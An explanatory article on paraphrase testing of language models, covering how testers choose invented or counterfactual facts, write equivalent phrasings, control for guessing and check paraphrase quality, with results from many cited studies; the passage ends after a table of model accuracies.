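# Testing Whether a Language Model Has Learned a Fact or Only a Phrasing

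## What is being tested, and why one question is not enough

A paraphrase test checks whether a language model answers a factual question correctly however it is worded. A model can answer correctly because it has learned the fact, or because the question resembles text from its training. Testers usually ask the model several differently worded questions about one fact, and count the fact as learned only if every answer is correct.

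### How a model comes to answer a question

A language model is a program that takes in text and assigns a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. To write, it picks a probable token, adds it to the text and predicts again. Training repeats this prediction across an enormous body of text and adjusts the model's weights, the numbers inside its neural network, to make the tokens that actually came next more probable.

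A language model learns facts while learning to predict the next word. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives the unfinished sentence "The author of 'A Room of One's Own' is". A model that learns to continue it with "Virginia Woolf" has learned a fact about literary history. The model also answers questions by predicting the next word. After "Who wrote The Origin of Species?" a good model gives "Charles" a high probability, and then "Darwin", because its training text contains many questions followed by answers. Developers strengthen this pattern with instruction tuning, which is further training on hundreds of thousands of questions and instructions with suitable responses.

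Training a language model only makes certain words more probable after certain other words. No separate step stores the fact that a sentence states. A tester therefore has to find out whether training on a sentence has produced anything more general than a tendency to finish that sentence.

### Writing a fact down and asking for it

In these tests, a fact is a statement that links a subject to one answer. Researchers usually write it in three parts, subject, relation and answer, as in (Dante, born-in, Florence), an example from *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2019). A tester can ask for the answer with a question ("Where was Dante born?") or a fill-in-the-blank sentence ("Dante was born in ___"). Most testers write a template for each relation, with a slot for the subject, and fill in the names.

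The choice between the two forms depends partly on the model. BERT, the Google model used in much of the early work, learned by filling in missing words from the words on both sides, so the gap could be anywhere. The models behind today's chatbots predict each word only from the words before it, as Jurafsky and Martin explain. Zhao, Yoshinaga and Oba (2024), in *What Matters in Memorizing and Recalling Facts?*, give the example of a gap followed by "and Tokyo are twin cities". A left-to-right model would have to fill this gap before reading "Tokyo". They solved this by showing the model the whole sentence with an instruction to name the missing word. Putting the gap at the end of the sentence also works.

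Suppose, then, that a developer trains a model on the sentence "Dalia Merrow was born in Lund". Merrow is an invented person, so the model cannot have met her anywhere else. A tester asks for her birthplace in five ways:

1. Where was Dalia Merrow born?
2. What is Dalia Merrow's birthplace?
3. Which city is Dalia Merrow a native of?
4. Complete the sentence: Dalia Merrow, born in
5. Which city does Dalia Merrow's passport give as her place of birth?

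Each line is a phrasing, one particular wording that asks for the fact. The five together form a paraphrase set.

### Two explanations of a correct answer

The model answers "Where was Dalia Merrow born?" with "Lund". One explanation is surface matching. The question contains "Dalia Merrow" and "born", the training sentence has both shortly before "Lund", and this overlap is enough to make "Lund" the most probable answer. Such a model should have trouble when the question uses "native of" instead of "born". The other explanation is integration, in which the model has stored the link between Merrow and Lund in a form it can use however the question is worded.

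A phrasing helps distinguish the two explanations only to the extent that they predict different results, and here both predict "Lund". Suppose, to use made-up numbers, that a surface-matching model and an integrated one would each answer this question correctly 95 times in 100. The ratio is 1, so a correct answer does not change the odds between them, and asking the same question again will not help. Now suppose the surface-matching model would answer the passport question correctly only 20 times in 100, and the integrated one still 95. A correct answer then multiplies the odds in favour of integration by 95/20, or 4.75.

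In practice, learning a fact and learning only a phrasing are probably two ends of a scale. A model might handle every wording that contains "born" or "birthplace" but fail on those that mention a native city or a passport. Another possibility, which Petroni and colleagues raised about their own results, is that BERT had merely learned which answers tend to occur near which subjects. A model that only associated "Merrow" with "Lund" could answer all five phrasings correctly, since each names her and calls for a place.

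Models sometimes give wrong answers to reworded versions of questions they have answered correctly. In *Hallucination-R1*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) kept only the questions that a model got right as first worded, generated five paraphrases of each, and counted a failure if the model answered any paraphrase with the same meaning incorrectly. OpenAI's GPT-5 failed on 12% to 26% of its questions, depending on the dataset and the paraphrasing model. Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, failed on 71% to 87%. These rates are close to the worst case, because the researchers had trained the paraphrasing model with a reward for wordings that produce errors. They also relied on other language models to check that the paraphrases kept the original meaning and to grade the answers. With one paraphrase instead of five, GPT-5's error rate was between 4.5% and 10%.

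In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) looked for the same weakness inside the models. They trained small classifiers, called probes, to tell true statements from false ones using a model's internal activity. Then they altered the statements with typos, inverted word order or translation, and trained and tested the probes again on the altered text. With Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, the probes separated simple true and false statements almost perfectly before the changes. The separation weakened as the statements became less like the model's training text, even on questions the model had answered correctly in their ordinary form. Typos and scrambled clauses distort a statement more than a clean paraphrase does, so the result makes surface matching plausible but doesn't establish how often it will affect answers to well-formed questions.

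### Who needs the distinction

This kind of test matters most to developers who add facts to a finished model by further training, a practice called knowledge injection, because their users will not know the wording of the training file. Jan, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Data Doping or True Intelligence?*, trained several models on 126 facts about events of 2024. They then asked one question per fact, reworded to share nothing with the training question except essential names. Llama 3.2 3B answered 61% of these correctly after training on questions and answers. After training on a translation exercise built from the same facts, it answered 12% correctly, hardly above the 5% to 10% that most of the models scored without training on the facts. The version trained on questions and answers scored only 30% on questions that required applying the fact in a broader setting. Rewording the question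 was an improvement on repeating it, but the study still used only one direct question to test each fact.

Knowledge editing, which alters a single fact in a trained model through a targeted change to its weights or inputs, has the same problem. An edit that moves Merrow's birthplace from Lund to Oslo is of little use if the model still answers "Lund" to the passport question.

Wording also matters when comparing models, because it can make one look better informed than another. Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, trained one set of models on English text and another on a Spanish translation of the same text. They then tested each set in its own language on ARC-Easy, a collection of multiple-choice science questions. The standard method picks the option whose exact words the model assigns the highest probability. By that method, the smallest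 English model scored 71.6% and its Spanish counterpart 66.3%. When the two models had to write out their answers, they scored 33.1% and 33.2%.

Janeiro and colleagues then scored each option, right or wrong, by the probability of its most likely paraphrase, and the gaps between matched models shrank to less than one point. Another English model, trained on text translated into Spanish and back, showed the same kind of gap under standard scoring, so the change of language cannot be the whole cause. The study was designed to give the models equal knowledge but did not measure whether it had, and translation may well lose some content. Still, a reader of a league table would have taken the five-point gap for a difference in what the models know.

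### From one prompt to many

The first large tests used one prompt per fact. Petroni and colleagues built a collection called LAMA, whose largest part covers 41 relations from the database Wikidata, with up to 1,000 facts each. They wrote one template for each relation, a sentence with a gap for the answer, and defined a model as knowing a fact if it could fill the gap. BERT-large ranked the right answer first for 32.3% of the Wikidata facts. They knew that other templates gave better or worse results, and argued that their figures were a lower bound on what a model knows. They compared this to an ordinary database, which returns nothing to a user who asks for "is-working-for" when the relation is named "works-for".

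They also varied the wording, using ten Wikipedia sentences for each of up to 100 facts per relation. The two BERT models and one version of ELMo, another early language model, gave the most consistent answers. But these models were also the most likely to have seen those sentences in training, so surface matching could also explain their consistency.

In *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2019) tried to raise the lower bound on what a model knows by asking each question in more ways. They extracted prompts from Wikipedia sentences that mention both subject and answer, and made others by translating existing prompts into German and back. Small changes in wording sometimes had large effects. BERT completed "DirectX is developed by" with "Intel", but correctly completed "DirectX is created by" with "Microsoft". Changing "plays in" to "plays at" in a template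 about players' positions raised accuracy on that relation by 23.2 percentage points.

Across all 41 relations, the smaller BERT model scored 31.1% with the hand-written prompts and 39.6% with a weighted combination of prompts. It scored 52.6% when a fact counted as correct if any prompt drew the right answer. Some of those extra successes must be luck, since more attempts give more chances to guess. Still, a single wrong answer is as hard to interpret as a single right one, because the model may lack the fact or the prompt may have failed to bring it out.

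Later collections include ParaRel, a small set of hand-written paraphrases from 2021, and the much larger MyriadLAMA, for which Zhao and colleagues wrote five templates per relation and had GPT-4 paraphrase each one 19 times. The question also changed over those years. Jiang and colleagues asked whether a model held a fact in any form, and Janeiro and colleagues explicitly ask the same question, but a test for integration has to show more than that.

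*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's knowledge of a fact over all paraphrases of the question, because an answer can change with the phrasing or with the method of picking words from the model's probabilities, leaving it unclear which answer should count. In practice, the paper tests only one question per fact, because sampling 1,000 answers to each question took too much computation to repeat for paraphrases. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) also makes the fact the unit of analysis and requires correct answers across equivalent phrasings.

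### The steps of the test

A test of this kind runs in six steps, and a mistake in any of them can pass for a finding about the model.

1. Facts. The tester chooses the facts to teach or to look for, such as Merrow's birthplace. Control facts, which are facts of the same kind that nobody taught the model, show how far guessing alone would get.
2. Phrasings. For each fact the tester writes a paraphrase set. It should include held-out phrasings, wordings that do not occur in the training text.
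3. Answers. The model receives each phrasing separately, so that its answer to one cannot supply the answer to the next.
4. Grades. A grader marks every answer correct or incorrect. The grader may be a simple comparison of strings or a second language model, and it has to cope with replies such as "Lund, Sweden" or "She is Swedish".
5. Score. The tester combines the marks. A model that misses only the passport question has 80% of the Merrow phrasings right, and under the rule that every answer must be correct it gets no credit for the fact.
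6. Inference. The tester decides what the score supports. The missed passport question may point to surface matching or to a badly chosen question, and five correct answers would still leave open how firmly the model holds to Lund when someone disputes it, which some researchers study under the name of belief depth.

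## Choosing facts the model could not already know or guess

A test of newly taught facts needs facts the model had not already learned. If Dalia Merrow were a real novelist with an encyclopedia entry, a model that answered "Lund" to all five phrasings after training might have given the same answers before. Its earlier training text might also have included her birthplace in dozens of different sentences, so the tester could not tell which phrasings were new to it. Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) note in *FictionalQA* that it is difficult to count how often a fact occurs in a model's training text.

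A fact can also be new to a model and still be easy to guess. Guessing is harder to rule out than prior knowledge, because training on some facts can improve a model's guesses about similar ones.

### Three sources of new facts

Invented facts give the tester the most control, since the tester chooses the names, the answers and the sentences that state them. But an invented name may belong to something real. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) describes two checks. The researchers searched the web for each made-up name, and they asked Llama 3.3 70B whether each item on their full list of real and made-up things existed. They dropped five of 156 candidates because the model answered incorrectly about them, and four of the five were made-up names.

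An invented name's resemblance to a real one is harder to catch. In *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-2 XL, an early OpenAI model, linked the invented name Nina Schopenhauer with philosophy, possibly because of Arthur Schopenhauer.

Deliberately false facts about real things are useful because prior knowledge leads to the wrong answer. Hou, An and colleagues (2026) built a set of such facts, called COUNTER, in *From Memorization to Absorption*. They had Qwen3-4B, a small open model, write an encyclopedia page on each subject to show its existing knowledge, including its mistakes. Another model then rewrote the page with different names, dates and numbers. In one example, the game *Resident Evil Village* comes from "Aetheris Studios" instead of Capcom. Before training, Qwen3-4B gave the new answer to only 2.8% of the questions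 about single facts.

The weakness of false facts is that the model can still give the old answer after training. Hou and colleagues sampled five answers to each single-fact question after training. The old fact appeared at least once for 24% to 47% of the questions, depending on the training method. A model that had learned more than a phrasing could therefore still get a reworded question wrong by giving the old answer.

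Facts about events after a model's training cutoff, the date its training text ends, are true and come with naturally written text. But they are new only to some models, and developers will train later models on them. Hou and colleagues' other set, BLANK, combines encyclopedia pages created after Qwen3-4B's cutoff with passages paired with questions the model had failed to answer. Without the documents, Qwen3-4B still answered 11.4% of the set's single-fact questions correctly, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered 24.6%.

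*AutoDataBench* (2026) avoids most of this overlap by using TALKIE, a model trained on English text published before 1931. The test covers 1,000 later facts, 100 per decade from the 1930s to the 2020s. However, few developers want to update a model with such old training data.

*MixSD* (2026) lists other weaknesses of test sets based on real facts or false versions of them, including ambiguous names and outdated information, and uses invented facts instead. Invented facts are probably the best default for a paraphrase test, because the model has no older answer that could interfere with the taught one. A developer who wants to correct outdated facts should still include some false versions of real facts, since the update will also have to replace an old answer.

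### How models learned from FictionalQA

FictionalQA is a collection of invented events, with documents and questions about them. Kirchenbauer and colleagues had GPT-4o write it in stages. GPT-4o first wrote 100 short event descriptions, each based on a given year and some random words, and was told to avoid science-fiction themes. It expanded each description into a fact sheet listing people, places, times and causes. From each sheet it wrote 15 documents in five styles: news, social media, encyclopedia, corporate manual and blog. Each document has five questions, for a total of 7,500.

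GPT-4o then tried to answer every question without seeing the document. The researchers discarded the questions it got right, along with exact duplicates, which left 3,036.

To compare memorising wording with learning facts, researchers trained Llama and Gemma models on ordinary web text mixed with 5% invented material from the collection. Models given fact sheets soon predicted those sheets almost perfectly, but almost immediately got worse at predicting sheets about other events. Models given the varied documents improved for a time on both the training documents and unseen ones.

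The varied documents also raised accuracy on multiple-choice questions more than the fact sheets did, although the sheets state the facts more directly. This suggests that a model can memorise wording quickly while learning little of the facts. However, the training set contained only 66 fact sheets, so the models trained on each sheet far more often than on each document, and this repetition may explain part of the result.

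### Asking the untrained model first

The obvious way to check for prior knowledge is to ask the model the test questions before training it. In *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026) did this with facts from two real databases, one biomedical and one academic. They asked six models, with between 1 and 8 billion weights, 1,000 randomly chosen questions from each database. One of their questions was which gene or protein acts as a carrier for the drug Acitretin.

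The models answered 3.8% to 4.9% of the biomedical questions correctly, and 5.0% to 6.0% of the academic ones. Larger models did no better than smaller ones. Real facts used in a test evidently don't need to be recent if they are obscure enough.

A model with a low average score will still have known or guessed some facts, so removing those facts individually is safer than relying on the average. In experiments that taught only the facts behind one question at a time, Dai and colleagues discarded a run if the model could already answer one of the run's training questions. The tester should also try every phrasing in the paraphrase set, because a model that fails on one wording may succeed on another, as BERT did when Jiang and colleagues asked it who made DirectX.

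A model that scores low before training may still guess well afterwards. Its low score may be partly due to giving answers in a different form from the one the tester expects. Training on a few hundred birthplaces teaches it to reply with a city and which cities come up most often, so its answers can improve even for people missing from the training text.

### Guessing by type

A model guesses by type when it ignores the subject and gives a likely answer of the right kind, such as a large city for any birthplace. Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan (2024) called this a shortcut in *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction*. A model asked for a person's occupation may answer "actor" because that word is generally associated with occupations.

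Ghosal and colleagues analysed the shortcut mathematically in a one-layer model, which divides its attention between the subject and the part of the prompt that expresses the relation. The model answers wrongly when its attention to the subject is d/S or less, where S measures how strongly it has stored the link between subject and answer, and d is a constant. It therefore falls back on a generic answer more easily when the fact is weakly stored. They also proved that further training on weakly stored facts can reduce the model's attention to the subject. This is a particular risk with newly taught facts, which a model may have seen only a few times.

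Models may learn to guess common answers for each type of fact before they learn individual facts. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, trained small models on biographies of invented people, each with six attributes such as birthplace and employer. They tested the models on sentence templates not used for that person in training. The models quickly learned how common each answer was. Their progress then stalled before they began to learn which answer belonged to whom, and the stall lasted longer when there were more people.

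During the stall, the models performed like an ideal guesser that knows the frequencies of the answers but nothing about any individual. Zucchet and colleagues call this level the "no knowledge baseline". They measure it as a loss, or prediction error, equal to the entropy of the answers:

−Σ p(a) log p(a)

where p(a) is the share of people with answer a. A model with a lower loss must have learned something about particular people. In a test that counts correct answers, the corresponding baseline is the share of the commonest answer. If 20% of the people in the test come from Lund, a model that always answers "Lund" scores 20%.

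More paraphrases do not remove this kind of guess, because every phrasing asks for a birthplace and the model repeats its answer. If a fifth of the people were born in Lund, a model that always answers "Lund" gets all five phrasings right for one fact in five. A model that guessed afresh on each phrasing, with a 20% chance of being right each time, would get all five right for only about one fact in 3,000 (0.2⁵ = 0.00032).

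Saynova and colleagues observed such repeated guesses by putting generated names into sets of paraphrased sentences and looking for answers that stayed among a model's top three predictions on at least five paraphrases. GPT-2 XL predicted Canadian citizenship for the invented "Balo Windhair" on five paraphrases and Ukrainian citizenship for "Serok Nuvrome" on six.

To find the cause, they replaced Windhair's name with "He" or "She". Canada was still among the ten most likely answers, so the sentence alone was enough to suggest it. For Nuvrome, the name suggested the answer, since Ukraine was among the model's top answers when they asked where that name was common. An ordinary test counts only the top answer, so fewer of these guesses would pass.

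A model may also guess real facts correctly without knowing them. Saynova and colleagues examined 1,209 facts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly from CounterFact, a collection used in research on knowledge editing. They found that 510 of the correct answers could have come from cues in the subject's name or the prompt.

A tester can make answers harder to guess by drawing them at random. In *Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge*, Cui, Wei and colleagues (2025) planted invented facts in documents to detect whether a developer had trained on the documents. For the invented dish "Heritage Pie", they had a language model list plausible countries of origin and picked one, Argentina, at random, so the dish's name gives no reliable clue to the answer.

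Cui and colleagues compared the trained model's loss on the planted statement with its losses on 1,000 versions that had other answers, such as France. They subtracted the average loss of those versions from the planted statement's loss and divided by the standard deviation of the versions' losses. A result below about −1.7 would occur by chance roughly 5% of the time. The result could also be low if the model already gave Argentina a higher probability than other answers before training, so it is still useful to check for this beforehand.

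### Control facts

Untaught control facts show how often the model can still guess correctly. They should use the same relations as the taught facts and have a similar spread of answers. In *Writability and the Pathway*, Gao, Tian and colleagues (2026) used 100 statements about invented subjects, such as "Altherion was founded in the year 1380". They taught 50 to GPT-2 by training memory modules attached to it, and held back the other 50, which were about different subjects.

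They compared four training methods, which differed in the parts of the modules they changed and in whether they penalised side effects. With every method, the model completed all 50 taught statements correctly. It also completed 29.3% of the controls correctly with two of the methods and 18.7% with the other two. Before training it had scored 0% on the controls, so the earlier check did not reveal this problem.

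Repeated answers probably explain much of the rise, because the correct answer for 35 of the 50 controls was also the answer to a taught fact. Gao and colleagues tested a simple guess that gave every subject the most common taught answer for the relation. This was correct for 38% of the taught facts and 26% of the controls. The trained model's scores on the controls therefore don't show that it knew anything about those subjects. On 68% to 81% of the controls, its reply contained a taught answer that belonged to a different subject.

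The same problem appeared with questions instead of unfinished statements. With the two methods that changed more of each module, 22% to 29% of replies about taught facts contained the correct answer, compared with 5% for the other two methods. But 22% to 31% of replies about controls contained a taught answer that was wrong, compared with 4% for the other two. Some of the apparent improvement may simply have come from the model giving taught answers more often.

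In a similar case, Kirchenbauer and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on documents covering two-thirds of the fictional events in FictionalQA, then tested it with four-option questions about all of them. Accuracy rose from 31.9% to 45.3% on the taught events and from 30.5% to 43.4% on the events left out. A tester who looked only at the taught events would have attributed the 13.4-point gain to learning facts from the documents, but the model gained 12.9 points on events it had never read about. The researchers could not identify the cause, but suspected that documents about different events overlapped more than intended. Many questions also had options that were easy to rule out.

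Another kind of control tests whether a model applies a taught answer too broadly. *The Future of Facts* (2026) describes an invented drug, Hoibalbali, that cures an invented disease. After teaching a model this fact, the researchers check whether it also accepts Hoibalbali as a cure for malaria. They use a real disease because the correct answer is clear, whereas nobody can say whether the drug cures a different invented disease.

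### One correct answer per fact

Each fact should have exactly one correct answer. Otherwise a model can give different correct answers to two phrasings, and a grader with one reference answer will mark one of them wrong. If the grader instead accepts every correct answer, a lucky guess becomes more likely. Dai and colleagues reported some accuracies relative to the highest achievable score because some of their biomedical questions had several correct answers. In a FictionalQA question about what a diary came to symbolise, the option "shared suffering" counts as correct and "shared suffering and humanity" counts as wrong.

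Birthplaces and founding years suit this test better than occupations or fields of work, since a person can have more than one occupation or field. A question about something that changes, such as a person's employer, needs to specify a date.

Two questions can also share one answer. Kirchenbauer and colleagues removed duplicate questions but kept duplicate answers. For one invented event, "Lake Ypsilon" is the answer both to where a "Ring of Silence Protocol" was first piloted and to where a sound-absorbing moat was first used. A model that merely associated the event with the lake could answer both correctly, so a tester who counted them as two facts would count one association twice.

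## Writing different questions that ask for the same fact

After choosing a fact with one correct answer, a tester writes several questions that share that answer. Small changes in wording can change a question's meaning, so a model that gives a different answer to the reworded question may be right.

### Paraphrases and quasi-paraphrases

For this test, two questions are paraphrases if they must have the same answer, whatever that answer is. *Illusions of Confidence?* (2026) gives a paraphrasing model a similar instruction: "same truth conditions, no new sub-questions".

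Many everyday rewordings are looser than this. *Apples to Apples?* (2026), a paper on comparing language models across languages, gives the example of "Do you know how to play chess?" and "Can you play chess?" Someone who knows the rules but has no board might say yes to the first and no to the second. Linguists call such pairs quasi-paraphrases, meaning they are close enough for most purposes but not strictly equivalent.

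"Which city is Dalia Merrow a native of?" is a quasi-paraphrase of "Where was Dalia Merrow born?" Suppose she was born in Lund, but her parents moved to Malmö when she was two weeks old and she grew up there. Many people would call her a native of Malmö. A model that had read about both cities could correctly answer "Malmö" to the first question and "Lund" to the second. A tester who counts the fact as learned only if every answer is "Lund" would wrongly record a failure.

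Published collections contain similar cases. Fierro and Søgaard (2022), in *Factual Consistency of Multilingual Pretrained Language Models*, treat "is originally from" as a paraphrase of "was born in". Zhao and colleagues include "spent the last years of life in" for place of death, but someone who died in a Malmö hospital may have spent those years living in Lund.

### Five kinds of change

Phrasings can differ in at least five ways. In the table, *The Salt Ledger* is an invented novel by Merrow.

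| What changes | Example | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | What is Dalia Merrow's birthplace? | A near-synonym may have a different meaning |
| Syntax | It was in which city that Dalia Merrow was born? | An awkward sentence may cause the error |
| Question or gap | Dalia Merrow was born in ___ | A year would also fit the gap |
| Added information | In which Swedish city was Dalia Merrow born? | The extra words make guessing easier |
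| Description instead of name | Where was the author of *The Salt Ledger* born? | The model may not know who wrote the book |

Changing the sentence seems to affect a model's answer more than changing the subject's name. Zhao and colleagues tested each change separately on BERT, using alternative names from Wikidata. The smaller BERT model gave the same answer to both versions in 57% of pairs that differed only in the name, but in 15% of pairs that differed only in the sentence template.

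### Near-copies and distant wordings

Five phrasings that differ by a word or two provide little more evidence than one. In the earlier made-up example, a correct answer to the passport question multiplied the odds in favour of integration by 4.75. If five phrasings are so alike that a model always answers them all the same way, five correct answers still multiply the odds by only 4.75. Correct answers to three phrasings different enough to be independent tests would multiply the odds by 4.75³, or about 107. Real phrasings fall between these two cases, since even very different ones usually name Merrow and ask for a city.

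MyriadLAMA shows that a model can answer close rewordings of a question more consistently than more varied versions of it. Zhao and colleagues grouped each hand-written template with GPT-4's rewrites of it. The smaller BERT model gave the same answer to 29% of pairs from the same group and 11% of pairs from different groups. Some of this gap may come from differences in meaning, because the hand-written templates deliberately approach the relation from different angles.

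Rewording a question can make it harder for a model even when the meaning stays the same. *SPENCE* (2026) tests models that turn English questions into database queries, and ranks paraphrases by how much their grammatical structure differs from the original. Models were less accurate on paraphrases that differed more. Human reviewers checked 300 paraphrases and found that more than 85% kept the original meaning, with similar rates for the most and least different ones.

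A tester should still not simply choose the wordings that differ most. Zhao and colleagues measured how much templates differed in meaning within three collections. The templates that Jiang and colleagues had extracted from Wikipedia differed most, but largely because some were wrong, such as "[X] to meet [Y]" for where a person worked.

### By hand, by template or by language model

People write accurate paraphrases, but few of them. ParaRel, a hand-written collection, has about seven prompts per fact, and some are nearly identical, such as "[X] works as [Y]" and "[X], who works as [Y]".

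A language model can reword questions in large numbers. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) describes using a model to paraphrase a set of 53,966 test questions. The model refused only 31, mostly because of explicit content.

MyriadLAMA combines the two methods. One researcher wrote the original templates, including a question for each relation, and GPT-4 rewrote them to bring the total to 100 for each of 41 relations. Filling these templates with alternative names for the subjects gives about 6.5 million prompts, or 263 for each combination of subject and relation. GPT-4 sometimes rewrote a template as if a gap held the wrong kind of thing. For "[X] used to work in [Y]", the researchers had to specify that [Y] was a place and not a company.

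The same researcher scored a mixture of templates from several collections without seeing which collection each came from. Of the 200 templates sampled from MyriadLAMA, 17% did not hold for every fact in their relation, compared with about 10% in ParaRel. In MyriadLAMA, 23% of the templates could be true of an answer that was wrong for the relation, compared with 21% in ParaRel. The researcher rated all 200 MyriadLAMA templates as natural English, which seems too lenient because the collection includes unnatural templates such as "[X] activated their life's beginning in [Y]".

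BELIEF, the evaluation that uses this collection, repeatedly draws prompts at random and records how much a model's accuracy changes from draw to draw. Llama 3 8B averaged 34% accuracy when it received only an instruction to supply the missing word, and its best draw scored almost 29 percentage points higher than its worst. When Zhao and colleagues added four solved examples before each prompt, written in the same template as the prompt, the average rose to 73% and the gap between the best and worst draws shrank to about two points.

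Much of the original variation therefore probably came from confusion about the task. The model gave a one-word answer 16% of the time without examples and 92% of the time with them. Examples have a drawback in a paraphrase test, though, because they show the model what kind of answer to guess.

Even a good template does not suit every fact. With no examples in the prompt, choosing the best template for each relation raised Llama 3 8B's accuracy from 34% to 71%. Choosing the best one for each individual fact raised it to 88%, although some of those answers must have been correct by chance.

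### The effect of grammar

MyriadLAMA's templates differ in several ways at once, so an error is hard to trace to any one change. Linzbach, Dimitrov and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Paraphrases*, avoided this by generating all their prompts from one pattern. Their collection, ConPare-LAMA, has about 34 million prompts covering 60 relations. The basic form is a short sentence such as "Paris is the capital of ___". Other forms add the type of the subject, the type of the answer, or both.

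The added information takes two grammatical forms. One uses an extra clause, as in "Paris is a city and is the capital of ___". The other uses an appositive, a noun phrase placed next to the name, as in "The city Paris is the capital of ___".

RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, correctly completed 6,105 of the Wikidata facts in the basic form. It got 80% of these right in all three versions with added clauses, but only 54% in all three with appositives. BERT and a third model, Luke, showed almost the same gap. Linzbach and colleagues suggest that appositives are harder because they are rarer in training text and because some of them separate the answer from the words that express the relation. A model that has given the right answer to one phrasing can therefore fail another because of its grammar.

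The added information also worked as a clue. BERT's accuracy on the Wikidata facts rose from 28% to 37% when a clause described the answer, as in "which is a country". The 37% figure is a best case, because for each fact the researchers chose the description that made the correct answer most probable, which requires knowing the answer.

Awkward English has a similar effect. In *The Effect of Scaling, Retrieval Augmentation and Form on the Factual Consistency*, Hagström, Saynova and colleagues (2023) cleaned up part of ParaRel and marked templates that sounded unnatural, such as "[X] died at [Y]" for a city and "[X] is native to [Y]" for a birthplace. They measured consistency, the share of phrasing pairs that get the same answer, right or wrong.

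In the six relations with such templates, LLaMA 65B, an early open model from Meta, gave the same answer to both templates in 77% of pairs where both were natural. Agreement was 62% when one template was awkward and 39% when both were, though the 39% figure varied widely between relations. A few of these templates may also have changed the meaning, as "native to" can.

Answers that didn't fit the sentence grammatically were also a problem. In three relations, Hagström and colleagues labelled answers that needed an article or a plural, such as "Sun" in "Solar Mass is named after Sun". LLaMA 65B was 43% consistent on facts with these answers and 68% consistent on the others.

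Across all 30 relations, LLaMA 65B was 71% consistent, only slightly more than LLaMA 7B, which has about a ninth as many weights and was 67% consistent. Hagström and colleagues suggest filtering out unnatural sentences when the aim is to measure knowledge under correct language use, but they also argue that a good model should give the same answer despite minor changes in wording. A paraphrase test could include a few awkward phrasings to check this, but should report those results separately.

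### Checking machine-written paraphrases

Instructions to a paraphrasing model help, but they can conflict. Yu and colleagues told their model to add no information and to keep the answer identical, but they also suggested making questions harder with double negatives, archaic language and nested clauses. A question written this way may technically keep its meaning and still mislead a careful human reader.

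The most basic check is whether the questions have the same answer. *The Flaw of Averages* (2025) used Gemini 2.0 Flash to check this for each pair of questions, and experts then corrected the results. The study also included similar-looking questions with different answers. A tester could likewise include "Where was Dalia Merrow's mother born?" to catch a checking model that answers yes for every pair.

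Two questions can have the same answer without asking for the same fact. If Merrow also went to school in Lund, a question about her school town would pass the check. A safer check is whether the two questions would have the same answer for any person.

A text search will find phrasings that contain the word "Lund" but miss less obvious clues, such as a mention of the Swedish city whose university dates from 1666. To find these, the tester can remove the subject and see what the model answers. If it answers "Lund" to a question that no longer mentions Merrow, the phrasing isn't testing what the model knows about her. Zhao and colleagues replaced subjects with meaningless text such as "N/A". For the relation "instance of", the answer "science" had an average probability of 8% across all templates, but 53% with the template "[Y] contains [X] as one of its elements".

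A phrasing should also specify the kind of answer expected. "Dalia Merrow was born in" could correctly end with a year, a city or a country. Hagström and colleagues found both Glasgow and Scotland among the possible answers for birthplaces, so a model could choose a true answer and still be marked wrong. Asking "Which city" solves this but also gives the model a small hint, so every phrasing in the set should include that hint.

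Exact duplicates are easy to remove. Zhao and colleagues deleted repeated templates and asked GPT-4 for replacements. Near-copies need a further check, such as measuring the share of words that two phrasings have in common.

People should then review at least a sample of the paraphrases. In *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026), annotators checked about 1,250 pairs and agreed with the automatic filter more than 92% of the time on every dataset. The researchers also tried a stricter filter that kept a paraphrase only if several model judges accepted it, and their findings still held.

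*Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) reports agreement of 96.9% to 98.0% between people and the filter on 1,072 pairs. The number of pairs from each of its three datasets is exactly the same as in the other paper, so the two probably share the same annotations and should not count as separate evidence. These figures don't show how often two people would agree with each other.

Machine-translated templates need closer review. Fierro and Søgaard translated ParaRel into 45 languages, and native speakers reviewed half of the templates in 11 of them. On average, the reviewers judged 16% of the templates they saw wrong and amended another 20%. The corrections made little difference to the models' average scores, raising accuracy and consistency by one or two points in a couple of languages.

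Faulty paraphrases distort results more when a fact counts as learned only if every answer is correct. If 3% of paraphrases were faulty, and the faults were spread at random, about 14% of sets of five would contain at least one (1 − 0.97⁵ ≈ 0.14). If 15% were faulty, the most the human check in *SPENCE* allows, the share would be about 56%. Checking a sample is enough to estimate how many paraphrases are faulty, but removing all the faulty ones requires reviewing every paraphrase.

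### Describing the subject instead of naming it

An indirect reference describes the subject instead of naming it. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, compared indirect references with ordinary rewording. They took 100 questions in six subjects from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam, and had GPT-4o write two new versions of each. The direct rewording used entirely different words, and the indirect version described key people or things by a property or an event. Six models answered all three versions.

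| Model | Original | Direct rewording (change in points) | Indirect reference (change in points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58.8% | 67.7% (+8.9) | 59.4% (+0.6) |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.9% | 46.9% (−6.0) | 49.0% (−3.9) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 29.2% | 33.3% (+4.1) | 26.0% (−3.2) |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 67.7% | 57.3% (−10.4) | 61.5% (−6.2) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 77.1% | 63.5% (−13.6) | 62.5% (−14.6) |
| Qwen3-235B | 83.3% | 69.8% (−13.5) | 68.8% (−14.6) |
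| Average | 61.5% | 56.4% (−5.1) | 54.5% (−7.0) |

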